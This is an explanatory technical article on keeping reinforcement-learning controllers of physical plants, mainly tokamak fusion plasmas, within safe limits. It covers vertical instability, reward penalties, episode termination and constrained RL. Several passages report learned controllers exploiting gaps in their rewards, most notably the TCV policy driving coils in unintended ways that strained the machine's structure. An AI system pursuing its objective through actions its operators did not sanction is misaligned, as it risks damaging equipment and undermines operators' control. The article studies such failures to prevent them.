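# Keeping reinforcement-learning controllers of physical plants within safe limits, with fusion plasma control as the main case

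## What a learned controller does in a tokamak, and how a plant gets damaged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical score of its performance. Engineers have used it to produce controllers for physical plants (a "plant" is whatever system is being controlled), including cooling systems, chemical processes and the tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor. Such plants have limits on temperature, pressure, current or position, and crossing one can damage them. Several methods help keep a learned controller within these limits, though none is a complete solution, and the most detailed published tests of them on real hardware were done on tokamaks.

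### The machine and its coils

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from the nuclei. Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* gives the temperature as hundreds of millions of degrees. A plasma that touches the wall loses heat and can damage the machine. Tokamaks run in pulses, called discharges or shots, which last from the formation of the plasma to its shutdown.

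A large electric current flows around the ring of plasma, and the control coils act on that current. Wai, Boyer and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U*, suggest thinking of the plasma and each coil as a pair of wires, which attract when their currents run in the same direction and repel when they run in opposite directions. Coils above and below the plasma move it up or down and stretch it. Coils on the outside adjust its radial position. A large coil in the hole of the ring works mainly as a transformer and drives the plasma current. The plasma's resistance drains that current, so the coil currents have to keep ramping throughout the pulse, which changes how close each coil is to its current limit.

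The plasma boundary is the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself. In a "limited" plasma, the boundary rests against a piece of the wall. In a "diverted" plasma, the coils create an X-point, where the field in the plane of the cross-section falls to zero and the boundary crosses itself. Heat and particles that leak out travel past the X-point to the divertor, a region with heat-resistant surfaces. The gap is the distance between the boundary and the wall.

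Designers like a plasma that is taller than it is wide, because it has more volume and keeps its energy longer. *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (Nelson, Garnier and colleagues, 2024) gives the time it keeps its energy as rising with roughly the 0.7 power of the elongation, the ratio of height to width. But an elongated plasma is vertically unstable. Coils above and below stretch it by attracting it from both ends, and the attraction between parallel currents strengthens as they get closer. If the plasma drifts slightly upward, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower one less hard, so the drift speeds up. If nothing corrects it, the displacement grows exponentially, at a rate that engineers quote per second. The moving plasma induces currents in the metal vessel that oppose the motion, which slows the growth but does not stop it.

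### Conventional control

No instrument measures the plasma boundary directly. Sensors around the vessel record magnetic flux and field, and a computer program uses those readings to find a distribution of current in the plasma that would produce them and also balance the plasma's pressure against the magnetic forces. Conventional shape control repeats this calculation, called equilibrium reconstruction, in real time.

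The results go to feedback loops, most of them of the PID type (proportional, integral, derivative). A PID loop takes the error e between the target and the estimated value and computes a command

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt.

In a PID loop, the proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term removes a persistent offset, and the derivative term damps the motion. Wai and colleagues describe how engineers apply these simple loops to a system with some 10 to 20 coils and at least as many shape quantities. Because every coil disturbs several quantities at once, engineers compute a response matrix T that relates a change in coil currents δI to the resulting change in shape, δy = T δI. They then invert T to find a combination of coils for each shape error, which gives each error its own loop. One version replaces the inversion with a small optimisation problem that minimises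 shape error while keeping the coil currents within their hardware limits, so conventional control can already handle some limits explicitly.

Vertical position, radial position and plasma current usually get dedicated control loops. The vertical loop has to be the fastest and sometimes runs on its own hardware. The loops also interfere with one another. On NSTX-U, a tokamak at Princeton, interaction with the shape controller degraded vertical control. Setting up these loops can take a lot of expert time, particularly for a plasma shape that nobody has run before.

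### The learned controller

Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL in Lausanne replaced this chain with a single neural network for the main part of a discharge on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV). *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes an improved version and its full interface.

At each step the controller receives an *observation*, which contains 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux from wire loops, 38 of the local magnetic field from probes, 19 of coil currents, and one of the difference in current between the two coils that drive the plasma current. The observation also contains the targets for that moment, such as the desired plasma current and 32 points on the desired boundary. The controller then outputs an *action*, here 19 voltage commands, one for each coil circuit. The function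 that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. On TCV the cycle repeats 10,000 times a second, which leaves 0.1 milliseconds for each step.

Training takes place in a simulator. An *episode* is one simulated run, from a starting state until time runs out or some condition ends it early. After every action the training program computes a *reward*, a single number that is higher when the simulated plasma is closer to its targets, and that can also fall when, say, a coil current grows too large. The learning algorithm looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

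r₀ + d·r₁ + d²·r₂ + d³·r₃ + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and d, the *discount factor*, is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With d = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 ms, a reward 10 ms ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A hazard that takes a whole second to develop would carry almost no weight at that setting.

Training uses two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates how much reward the current policy will collect, and the algorithm uses those estimates to improve the actor. Only the actor runs on the machine, so it has to be small enough to meet the 0.1 ms deadline, while the critic can be much more complex.

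The policy works from raw magnetic readings and does not explicitly estimate the gap or the vertical position, so a separate safety device that checks those quantities must compute them itself. The reward is computed only during training. If a designer has expressed a limit as a penalty in the reward, nothing calculates that penalty during a real discharge, and how well the controller keeps to the limit depends on its trained weights.

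### How damage happens

The simplest way a tokamak gets damaged is that the plasma touches the wall. SPARC, the tokamak of the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will probably run with a gap of only about 2 cm between the plasma and the outer wall, because its radio-frequency heating works poorly across a wider gap. Nelson and colleagues warn that even a small radial disturbance could close that gap, and that the plasma stores so much energy at full performance that the wall materials could not tolerate contact.

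A disruption is a sudden loss of confinement. The plasma loses its heat and then its current very quickly, which puts a large thermal load on nearby surfaces and strong electromagnetic forces on the structure. De Vries, Johnson and colleagues report in *Survey into the occurence of disruptions and their root causes at JET* that disruptions of plasmas holding more than 4 megajoules could damage the carbon wall of JET, the large European tokamak in England. They expected the threshold to fall to 1 or 2 megajoules for the metal wall that replaced it.

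In a vertical displacement event, the plasma moves uncontrollably up or down until it hits the wall. These events tend to produce the highest forces. In a survey by de Vries and colleagues, these and other failures of vertical stability made up 42% of the disruptions with the greatest force on the vessel, after allowing for plasma current. The forces can also be lopsided. Riccardo, Kaye and colleagues began the study reported in *Asymmetric Vertical Displacement Events at JET* after JET staff found that a sideways shift of the entire vessel had damaged mechanical components. The sideways force scales with the product of magnetic field, plasma current and plasma size. On that basis, *The rotation of plasma current asymmetries during disruptions in JET* estimates that the force would be about 20 times higher in ITER, the international reactor in southern France, than in JET.

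The control equipment can also fail. Too much current overheats a coil or its power supply, and coils that carry current in a magnetic field exert force on their supports. In one case at JET, the vertical controller kept reacting to a rotating magnetic disturbance in the plasma. This overheated the amplifiers that drove the vertical control field, and when they shut down, vertical control was lost.

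How often disruptions happen varies widely. EXL-50U, operated by the Chinese company ENN, is a spherical tokamak, a compact type with a narrow central hole. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of the 251 discharges before the tests of a learned controller disrupted, or 38%. Vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the identified causes, excess radiation for 13%, and magnetic disturbances that had stopped rotating ("locked modes") for 5%.

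Xing and colleagues compare these figures with two from JET. The disruption rate there fell from about 15% to below 4% over a decade, and in a database of 4,854 disruptions, about 41% developed strong asymmetries in the plasma current of the kind that accompany vertical displacement. They treat the 41% as roughly comparable to their own 77%, but the comparison is loose, because an asymmetry during a disruption shows that the plasma moved vertically at some stage, not that this movement started the disruption. De Vries and colleagues, whose survey reported the falling rate, recorded a vertical displacement event only if it began before the plasma lost its heat. By that count, vertical instability was the last step before disruption in 3.9% of the 1,654 unintended cases.

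The difference between the machines is therefore larger than the comparison with 41% suggests. If the 77% applies to all 95 disrupted shots, about 29% of EXL-50U's discharges ended in vertical displacement. At JET, about 65 of 22,243 did, or 0.3%. Part of this difference surely comes from the machines' maturity and from definitions. JET's rate was higher in exploratory campaigns, and the survey left out discharges below one million amperes.

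JET's disruption rate did not stay below 4%. *The influence of an ITER-like wall on disruptions at JET* reports that it rose to 10% when operation with the metal wall began, and Gerasimov (2020) found an average of 16.1% for unintended disruptions over the metal-wall period up to 2016. The change of wall material undid a decade of improvement. Better magnetic control would have prevented only some of JET's disruptions. De Vries and colleagues traced 15.8% of unintended disruptions in the carbon-wall years directly to control errors, 42.3% to plasma physics alone, and 22% to the failure of a subsystem such as heating.

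### Kinds of limit

Some limits apply to actuators, the devices through which a controller acts. A power supply cannot output more than its maximum voltage, but the current in a coil keeps building up while the voltage is on, so a series of individually permissible voltage commands can push the current past its limit.

Other limits apply to the state of the plant, which includes the gap and the plasma's height, current and density. The controller can change these only indirectly, through the actuators and with some delay. Entering a state beyond a stated limit violates a constraint, just as overdriving a coil does.

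A limit on accumulated wear applies to many discharges together. ITER's engineers have budgeted for disruptions in at most 10% of high-current plasmas and for vertical displacement events in at most 1%. The machine should survive any single event within that budget. A controller that loses vertical control of the plasma once in fifty discharges would exceed the 1% limit, but nobody could tell this from a single discharge.

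The limits in all of these cases can be hard or soft. The plant must never cross a hard limit, such as wall contact at full power on SPARC. Crossing a soft limit does some harm, which grows with the size and duration of the excess. On EXL-50U, for example, plasmas in the diverted shape commonly oscillate vertically by about 5 cm under the existing PID control. This does not wreck the machine each time, but it makes discharges less reliable and spoils the transfer of heating power from the antenna. The same quantity can have both limits, with the soft one some way inside the hard one.

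### The recoverable region

A plant can be within all its limits and already beyond saving. Let z be the height of the plasma above its target, and suppose that

dz/dt = γz + bu, with |u| ≤ u_max.

Here γ is the growth rate, u is the controller's command, and b converts the command into a vertical speed. If the plasma has drifted upward, the best available response is full power downward, u = −u_max. The plasma then moves back only if γz is smaller than b·u_max, that is, if

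z < b·u_max/γ.

The controller can overcome the instability only below this height. The same holds for downward displacements, with the signs reversed. A plant's recoverable region is the set of states from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the plant within its limits from then on.

With illustrative values of γ = 400 per second and b·u_max = 12 metres per second, and the wall 5 cm from the target position, an uncorrected displacement doubles every 1.7 ms. The coils cannot reverse a displacement larger than 12/400 = 0.03 m, or 3 cm. At full power, they return a plasma at 2.5 cm to its target in about 4.5 ms. A plasma at 3.5 cm is still 1.5 cm from the wall, so an alarm set at the wall would not have sounded. Even with the coils at full power against it, that plasma hits the wall about 3.5 ms later. The plant and its power supply determine the 3 cm limit, so training can only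 affect how much of the recoverable region a policy uses.

Delay shrinks the region further. If the command stays at zero for a time τ before the response begins, the displacement meanwhile grows by a factor e^(γτ), so the starting displacement must lie below

(b·u_max/γ)·e^(−γτ).

A delay of 1 ms reduces the recoverable distance from 3 cm to 2.0 cm. The growth rate γ appears twice in this expression, so it is the most dangerous quantity to underestimate. If γ is really 800 per second, the recoverable distance with the same delay is only about 0.7 cm.

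Real machines differ widely in this respect. Wai and colleagues collected the sample growth rates below, and the other two columns follow from the equation above.

| Tokamak | Growth rate (per second) | Doubling time | Recoverable distance lost to a 1 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER (France) | 5–20 | 35–139 ms | 0.5–2% |
| KSTAR (South Korea) | 20 | 35 ms | 2% |
| NSTX-U (Princeton) | 30–120 | 6–23 ms | 3–11% |
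| DIII-D (San Diego) | 100–400 | 1.7–7 ms | 10–33% |

Instabilities tend to grow more slowly in larger machines and those with thicker walls. Wai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that delays should be 30 to 100 times shorter than the growth time 1/γ, which means less than a tenth of a millisecond for the illustrative plasma. Xing and colleagues assumed a measurement delay of 1 ms when they compared controllers in simulation. Ghim Young-chul of the Korean institute KAIST raised a related doubt about the TCV controller, telling Physics World that TCV has copper coils, whereas the superconducting coils of other tokamaks add delay when they regulate current.

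The one-line equation ignores the time a coil takes to build up current and the time during which the vessel wall shields the plasma from the coil's field. Nelson and colleagues included these effects in a simulation of SPARC. They displaced the plasma instantly and found that the controller could bring it back from up to about 3.5 cm, or 6% of the plasma's minor radius (half its width). Experience on several tokamaks suggests that a limit of 2% means certain loss of control, 4% is marginal, more than 5% is safe and more than 10% is robust. They estimate that most disturbances on SPARC should stay within 3%, but that a bad combination could reach 5%, or 2.9 cm, leaving about 6 mm to spare. A few checks with a more complete nonlinear model agreed with the 3.5 cm limit to within 10%, though Nelson and colleagues caution that the real limit could be significantly smaller.

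The plasma must also avoid touching the wall on its way back to the target. Delay lets it travel further out before it turns, and because SPARC's gaps are small, a plasma displaced by the largest recoverable distance would probably touch the wall. Nelson and colleagues therefore displaced a family of plasmas by 2.85 cm and counted one as "caught" only if it came back and stayed at least 1 cm from the wall throughout. The controller caught them all with the coil current limited to 20,000 amperes, but at 15,000 amperes it lost several of those whose displacement grew fastest. Higher voltage could make up for delay, up to a point. With a filter time of 0.2 ms on the sensor signals, 300 volts was enough, while 1 ms required about 450 volts.

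Designers of later reactors set the same margin through their choice of power supplies. *Yinsen* (2026) simulates the tokamak of that name, proposed for ships and off-grid sites, and finds that it could recover from a vertical displacement of about 10 cm with 2,000 volts and 100,000 amperes on a dedicated vertical coil. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) instead calculates the growth rate that a given voltage can handle. For plasmas like those of ARC, the power plant planned to follow SPARC, control limited to 500 volts fails at growth rates above roughly 10 per second, and the plasmas in the study range from 1.8 to 11.2 per second. Lower voltage, longer delay and a slower supply may each be tolerable alone, but together they reduce the margin further.

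### Why switching off is not always safe

For many plants, the obvious response to a misbehaving controller is to cut the power. This works when γ in the equation above is negative, because a disturbance then dies away without any command. A distillation column without heat stops boiling and cools down. Cutting power to a cooling system is less simple because the servers or machinery it cools keep producing heat, but there is usually time to shut them down or start a backup.

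An elongated plasma has a positive γ, so a command of zero lets the instability grow. With the illustrative values, a plasma 1 cm off its target reaches the wall 4 ms after the command drops to zero. Ending a discharge safely requires controlling the plasma while its current and heat drain away, and this phase can be harder than the one before it. Some of the shapes that SPARC might pass through during this phase are further from the stabilising wall, and Nelson and colleagues calculate growth rates above 100 per second for them, compared with at most about 70 near the normal operating point.

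JET's protection system could start an emergency shutdown, but de Vries and colleagues found that this quite often led to loss of control and destabilised the plasma further. Another option is massive gas injection, in which a valve floods the chamber with gas to end the pulse or soften a disruption. JET ended 896 pulses this way between the installation of its metal wall and 2016, according to *Overview of disruptions with JET-ILW* (2018). De Vries and colleagues advise weighing the consequences of the injection against those of the disruption it is meant to soften.

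## Limits in the training objective: penalties and ended episodes

The simplest way to make a learned controller stay within a limit is to build the limit into its training. The designer lowers the reward as the simulated plant approaches the limit, or stops the episode when the plant crosses it, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy that loses as little reward as possible. The learned controllers on TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U were all trained with some version of this method.

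### From errors to a single score

A tokamak controller has several goals. Tracey (2023), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on the TCV work, lists them in order: sustain the plasma, stabilise its position, then control its shape. A learning algorithm needs a single reward value at each step, so the designers had to convert errors in amperes and centimetres into values they could combine.

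They first converted each error into a score between 0 and 1, using two reference values called "good" and "bad". In the version that Tracey and colleagues use, an error e scores

s(e) = min(1, 2/(1 + 19^x)), where x = (e − good)/(bad − good).

An error at or below the good value scores 1. At the bad value, x is 1 and the score is 2/20, or 0.1. The equation in Tracey and colleagues swaps the good and bad values, contrary to their own text. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), who trained controllers for DIII-D with the same function, give the correct equation.

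The formula's result depends heavily on the reference values. The table shows the results for an error in the plasma boundary with three sets of values: the defaults for TCV, a stricter pair that Tracey and colleagues also tried, and those for DIII-D.

| Boundary error | TCV default (good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm) | TCV strict (good 0, bad 2.5 cm) | DIII-D (good 0, bad 8 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
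| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.05 |

The next step merges the scores. One option is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together (each raised to the power of its weight) and so falls to zero if any one of them does. The other is a function called SmoothMax:

SmoothMax = Σ w_i s_i e^(α s_i) / Σ w_i e^(α s_i).

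Here w_i is the weight of score s_i, and α sets how much the worst score counts. When α is negative, SmoothMax behaves like a soft minimum, despite its name. For two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.3, α = 0 gives their average, 0.6, while their geometric mean is 0.52. With α = −5, the value used for DIII-D, SmoothMax gives 0.328, so the reward depends almost entirely on the worse score. Raising the better score from 0.9 to 1.0 even lowers the result slightly, to 0.321.

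Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, instead used a plain average of three scores, for plasma current, radial position and vertical position. They scored vertical position strictly, giving a 5 cm error only 0.05. But by their formulas, a plasma 5 cm too high and otherwise perfect still receives a reward of 0.67 per step, out of a possible 0.97. With SmoothMax at α = −5, the reward would be 0.07. In their experiments, a separate PID loop handled fast vertical control, which made averaging less dangerous than it would have been if the policy were the only controller.

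On TCV, the designers scaled the reward so that one second of perfect control earns 100 points, or 0.01 per step. The reward has components for limits as well as targets. For a simple task of holding a plasma steady, Tracey and colleagues combined four components: plasma current, plasma shape, the currents in the shaping coils, and the currents in the ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current.

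A plasma can score well on shape and still be too close to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues score the average distance between the actual and the desired boundary. If 31 of 32 boundary points are off by 0.5 cm and the last one bulges by 8 cm, the average is 0.73 cm and the score is still 0.87, although an 8 cm bulge would close the gap to the wall on many machines. In a milder case, one of their discharges with more heating than the reference, the policy kept the centre of the plasma on target while the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. Tracey and colleagues combine the errors at individual boundary points with SmoothMax, which can give the worst point more weight. This still measures distance from the target, so designers who care about distance from the wall have to score it separately.

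### Ending the episode

None of these scores can fall below zero, so the most a policy can lose by crossing a soft limit is the reward for the steps it spends there. For hard limits, designers add termination conditions. On TCV these covered, among other things, the maximum current in a coil and the edge safety factor, which measures how tightly the magnetic field lines wind around the plasma near its edge. A plasma whose safety factor is too low tends to disrupt. The simulator calculated five small time steps for every command and checked the conditions at each one, so even a brief violation counted. A policy that triggered a termination condition received a large negative reward and lost everything it could have earned in the rest of the episode.

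Subbotin and colleagues ended an episode when the plasma's shape parameters were more than 16 cm from their targets. They did this "to facilitate the training" and describe no extra penalty. At 16 cm the score is already below 0.006, so there is little reward left to lose. Ending the episode does save the computing time that would go into simulating a plasma the policy has already lost control of. On the simulator for TCV, a typical step during training takes about two seconds, and a full one-second discharge takes about five hours.

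Xing and colleagues, whose controller handled only vertical position on EXL-50U, ended an episode when the plasma was 5 cm or more from the midplane, or after 500 steps. Their reward was simply the reduction in displacement since the previous step:

r_t = |Z_(t−1)| − |Z_t|,

where Z is the vertical position. This gives the learning algorithm useful information at every step, but it also changes what an ended episode costs. A plasma that stays where it is earns nothing, wherever it is. A plasma that reaches 5 cm and ends the episode therefore scores exactly the same as one that reaches 5 cm and stays there for the remaining steps. Loss of control counts as a persistent offset of 5 cm. On TCV, by contrast, every step of good control earns something, so survival has a value of its own. With a reward that is always negative, an early end would even be an advantage, because it would stop the losses.

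A policy can also learn about the recoverable region from a termination condition, even though the reward has no term for that region. In the illustrative case from the previous section, a plasma displaced by 3.5 cm can no longer be recovered and hits the wall 3.5 ms later, which is 35 steps at TCV's rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 35 steps ahead keeps about 70% of its weight, so the critic can learn to assign a very low value to a 3.5 cm displacement, and the actor can learn to avoid it. This requires training episodes that reach the edge of the region and a simulator that places that edge correctly.

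### Avoiding what the simulator gets wrong

Designers also use rewards and terminations to keep a policy away from conditions that their simulator represents badly. The TCV team called this "learned-region avoidance" and used it to address a problem with the coil power supplies. When the current in a coil had to change direction and the controller requested too low a voltage, the supply could get stuck and deliver no current for an extended period. The team found this hard to model, and it threatened accuracy and stability.

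They therefore left the fault out of the simulator and added a reward component that penalized coil currents near zero. A termination condition would not have worked, because a current cannot change direction without passing through zero. The penalty applied at every step near zero, so the policy learned to command a high voltage and cross quickly. On the machine, this kept the coils from getting stuck.

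The method depends on somebody knowing about the simulator's fault, because nobody can mark a region for an error they haven't noticed. In this case, the team had seen coils stick and could describe the conditions using a quantity that the simulator did calculate.

### The ohmic coils

TCV has two ohmic coil circuits, 16 shaping coils in two banks of eight, and a fast vertical control circuit inside the vessel. Conventional controllers usually give these coils separate jobs, but the learned controller's training did not require this. In some early discharges, the learned controller ran the two ohmic circuits at different currents and used the E coils, one of the banks of shaping coils, to produce the effect one of the ohmic coils would normally have.

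This worked for the plasma, but the combination of currents put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, and no component of the reward measured those forces. For later discharges, the developers added a component that rewarded the policy for keeping the two ohmic currents close together. It was still part of the design in 2023, when Tracey listed stable ohmic-coil currents in a talk as a condition on shape control.

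*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected solutions in machine learning, gives a different account. It quotes an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, who said that the controller used coils "that were not meant to keep the plasma stable", which put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. He said the Lausanne physicists were surprised that it worked, but asked the team not to do it again because they feared it would eventually break the machine. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team removed the policy's control of the auxiliary coils and retrained it.

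The added reward component is the better-supported account of the remedy. It comes from the developers' description of the experiments, and the published controllers still commanded all 19 circuits, including both ohmic circuits and all the E coils. In the passages from Riedmiller, he describes the strain and the request to stop but does not mention removing any coils. He may also have been describing a different incident, since the coils in the interview were helping with stability rather than driving current.

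Removing a coil from the policy's outputs would protect more reliably than adding a reward component, because the policy could not use that coil whatever happened during the discharge. A policy trained with the extra reward component can still produce unequal currents, since it has only learned that they scored badly in simulation. However, removing the E coils would have been a drastic step, because the policy needed them to shape the plasma.

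An incomplete reward can still produce a harmless solution. When the TCV team rewarded a policy only for controlling the plasma's position and current, the policy made the plasma round, although the reward did not specify a shape. A round plasma has no vertical instability, so this was safer than the elongated shape it started from.

On EXL-50U, Guo and colleagues used a reward that covered plasma current and position but not shape, and the policy let the currents in two pairs of shaping coils fall almost to zero. It also relied more on the coils that are best at moving the plasma radially, and less on those that mainly control its vertical position. The discharges remained stable, but Guo and colleagues warn that the same pattern could reduce the vertical stability margin in high-performance plasmas, where displacements grow faster. They conclude that the reward should include stability.

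### A penalty that is too small

Even when the designer has thought of the right limit, the penalty for crossing it can be too small. Suppose a policy can keep the plasma well away from the wall and earn a reward of 0.80 per step. It can also run the plasma closer to the wall, where it matches the target shape better and earns 0.85, but with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contact at each step. Contact ends the episode and incurs a penalty P. The discount factor is 0.99.

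The safe policy has an expected discounted reward of

0.80/(1 − 0.99) = 80.

The risky policy collects 0.85 per step, minus the expected penalty, and continues to the next step with probability 0.9999:

(0.85 − 0.0001·P)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999).

With no penalty this comes to about 84, so the algorithm prefers the risky policy even though contact ends the episode. The two policies are equal when

P = 0.05/0.0001 − 0.99 × 0.80/(1 − 0.99) = 500 − 79 ≈ 420.

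The first term is the extra reward per step divided by the chance of contact per step. The second is the future reward the policy loses when the episode ends. Termination supplies only 79 of the 500 the designer needs, and the penalty must supply the rest.

The risky policy still scores higher with a penalty of 400, even though that is 400 times the best possible reward for a step. At 10,000 steps per second, that policy touches the wall in 63% of one-second discharges.

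The discount factor causes most of the trouble. Without discounting, the safe policy in the example would average 80 points on TCV's scale of 100 for a perfect second, and the risky one about 54, because its discharges tend to end early. But a discount factor of 0.99, which the TCV team used, gives training a horizon of only about 10 ms, and the chance of contact in that time is 1%. Subbotin and colleagues used 0.9 with steps of 1 ms, which also gives a horizon of 10 ms. In the example, a discount factor above about 0.998 would make the safe policy preferable without any penalty, but estimates of reward over a longer horizon are noisier and harder to learn from.

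Rarer accidents need larger penalties. If the chance of contact is one in a million per step and the gain is still 0.05, the penalty has to exceed about 49,900. A policy with that chance of contact would hit the wall in about 1% of one-second discharges, the same share that ITER's engineers have budgeted for vertical displacement events. Designers rarely know the chance of contact in advance, so they have no sure way to calculate the right penalty.

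A penalty also has no effect unless the accident occurs during training. Xing and colleagues trained their policy for 100,000 steps, Subbotin and colleagues needed about 500,000 on average, and Guo and colleagues used about a million. If contact occurred once per million steps, the longest of these runs would include about one contact. Training adds random variation to the commands, which makes contact more frequent, but the extra contacts mostly reflect the behavior of a noisier policy than the one that will run on the machine.

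### Strict rewards and exploration

Making every penalty very large and every score strict can make it harder for a policy to learn. At the start of training, the policy does almost everything badly, and the algorithm improves it by comparing bad attempts with slightly less bad ones. In the table above, reducing an error from 10 to 5 cm raises the default TCV score by about 0.1, but under the strict reference values it raises the score by less than 0.006, which is easy to lose in the noise.

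Tracey and colleagues tested this trade-off in simulation. When the task was to hold a plasma in the shape it already had, the strict reward cut the average boundary error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. The policy started close to its goal, so it needed little exploration. They then tried a "snowflake" plasma, in which the policy has to create two X-points and bring them together. Training usually failed when they applied the strict values to the X-point positions from the start. The policies typically could not bring in the second X-point correctly, and the boundary error averaged 4.5 cm, against 1.1 cm with the default reward. The strongly negative α made the problem worse, because progress on the boundary hardly changed the reward while the X-point score was still near zero.

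Training first with the default reward and then with the strict one solved this, reducing the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 cm. The same amount of extra training with the default reward reduced it only to 0.54 cm. On the real machine, the resulting policy tracked the X-points with an average error of 1.7 cm, compared with 3.7 cm in an earlier discharge. But the vertical oscillations grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. One discharge is not enough to tell whether the stricter reward contributed to this, but it shows that accuracy on a rewarded quantity is a poor guide to whether the plasma will survive.

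Researchers who work on legged robots have looked for a middle way between mild penalties and immediate termination. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", replaced the fixed rule for ending an episode with a probability that grows with the size of the violation:

δ = max over i of p_i · min(1, c_i/c_i,max).

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i (zero if it is within the limit), c_i,max is a running average of the largest recent violations, and p_i is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit. The simulation continues after a violation, but the algorithm multiplies the present and all future rewards by 1 − δ, which has the same effect on average as ending the episode with probability δ. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum and p_i is 0.25, then δ is 0.125 and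 the policy loses an eighth of its present and future rewards. As the policy improves, c_i,max shrinks, so the same violation reduces the rewards more.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i to 1 for the most important limits, such as collisions of the robot's body or knees with the ground. For the others, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They first compared this with stricter schemes in simulation on flat ground, using Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres per joint. Policies trained to lose all future reward at any violation learned nothing and earned zero reward, as did policies trained with p_i = 1 for every limit. An untrained robot probably always violates some limit, so it never gets far enough to learn to walk. The graded scheme earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their reproduction of a more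 complex constrained algorithm earned 593 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time.

On the real robot, the graded version cleared stairs, a slope and a platform in 79% of attempts, and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. That violation rate is good for a motor that tolerates brief overloads, but it would be too high for a tokamak wall at full power.

The timescale is different too. Chane-Sane and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.99, but their robot makes 50 decisions per second, so its training counted rewards up to about two seconds ahead. At TCV's rate, the same discount factor covers only 10 ms. This matters because the method relies entirely on the loss of future reward. In the wall example above, that loss was 79, but the designer needed 500.

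Gradual tightening did not always help. When Tracey and colleagues slowly moved the reference values from lenient to strict on the simple holding task, the result was hardly better than the default. They suspect that the critic could not adapt quickly enough to the changing reward. Their algorithm also reused old simulation data with the old rewards still attached, whereas Chane-Sane and colleagues used an algorithm that learns only from fresh data. This may explain part of the difference in results.

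With all of these methods, the designer still has to balance limits against performance by hand. Reward functions for legged robots often have a dozen terms. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for several such robots with the limits stated separately from the reward, which left only one reward coefficient to tune. That approach usually sets a maximum expected cost for each limit.

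### During the discharge

The reward and the termination conditions exist only in training, so neither enforces a limit while the policy runs on the machine. If a DIII-D plasma drifts 16 cm from its target, the policy keeps issuing commands, although the simulated episode would have ended. Its training included no data from beyond that point, so its commands there are extrapolation. The same is true of the EXL-50U policy beyond 5 cm. The method of Chane-Sane and colleagues does train the policy on recovering from violations, because its simulation continues after them.

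The exception is a limit built into the policy's output. Xing and colleagues' network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the control program converts to a voltage between −180 and 180 volts. The policy cannot request a voltage outside that range, however badly it has learned, but this does not limit the coil current. Guo and colleagues convert their commands in the same way, and state that their controller still needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock system to protect the machine. The TCV developers recommend the same kind of protection for any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions.

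## Limits on expected cost: constrained reinforcement learning

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to decide how much reward to subtract for wall contact, but a machine's engineers are more likely to know how much contact they can accept. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an allowed amount of violation for each limit, and the training algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most reward without exceeding those amounts.

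### What the budget permits

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with added cost functions. At each step the training program computes a cost as well as a reward. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

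maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here d is the budget, not the discount factor. A plant with several limits has a cost and a budget for each.

Suppose the cost is 1 for a wall contact, which ends the discharge, and 0 otherwise. Then J_C is the probability of contact in a discharge, and d = 0.01 allows contact in 1% of discharges, regardless of which ones. If 20 of 1,000 discharges use a difficult plasma shape, half of those end at the wall, and the other 980 have no contact, the policy satisfies the constraint even though it is too unreliable to use for that shape.

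The standard definition discounts future costs in the same way as rewards, which can make the cost limit ineffective on a fast plant. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10,000 steps per second, a wall contact 50 ms into the discharge counts as only 0.99^500, or 0.0066. A policy that hit the wall at that moment in every discharge would still satisfy a limit of d = 0.01. Designers can avoid this by adding up costs without discounting, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) did in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

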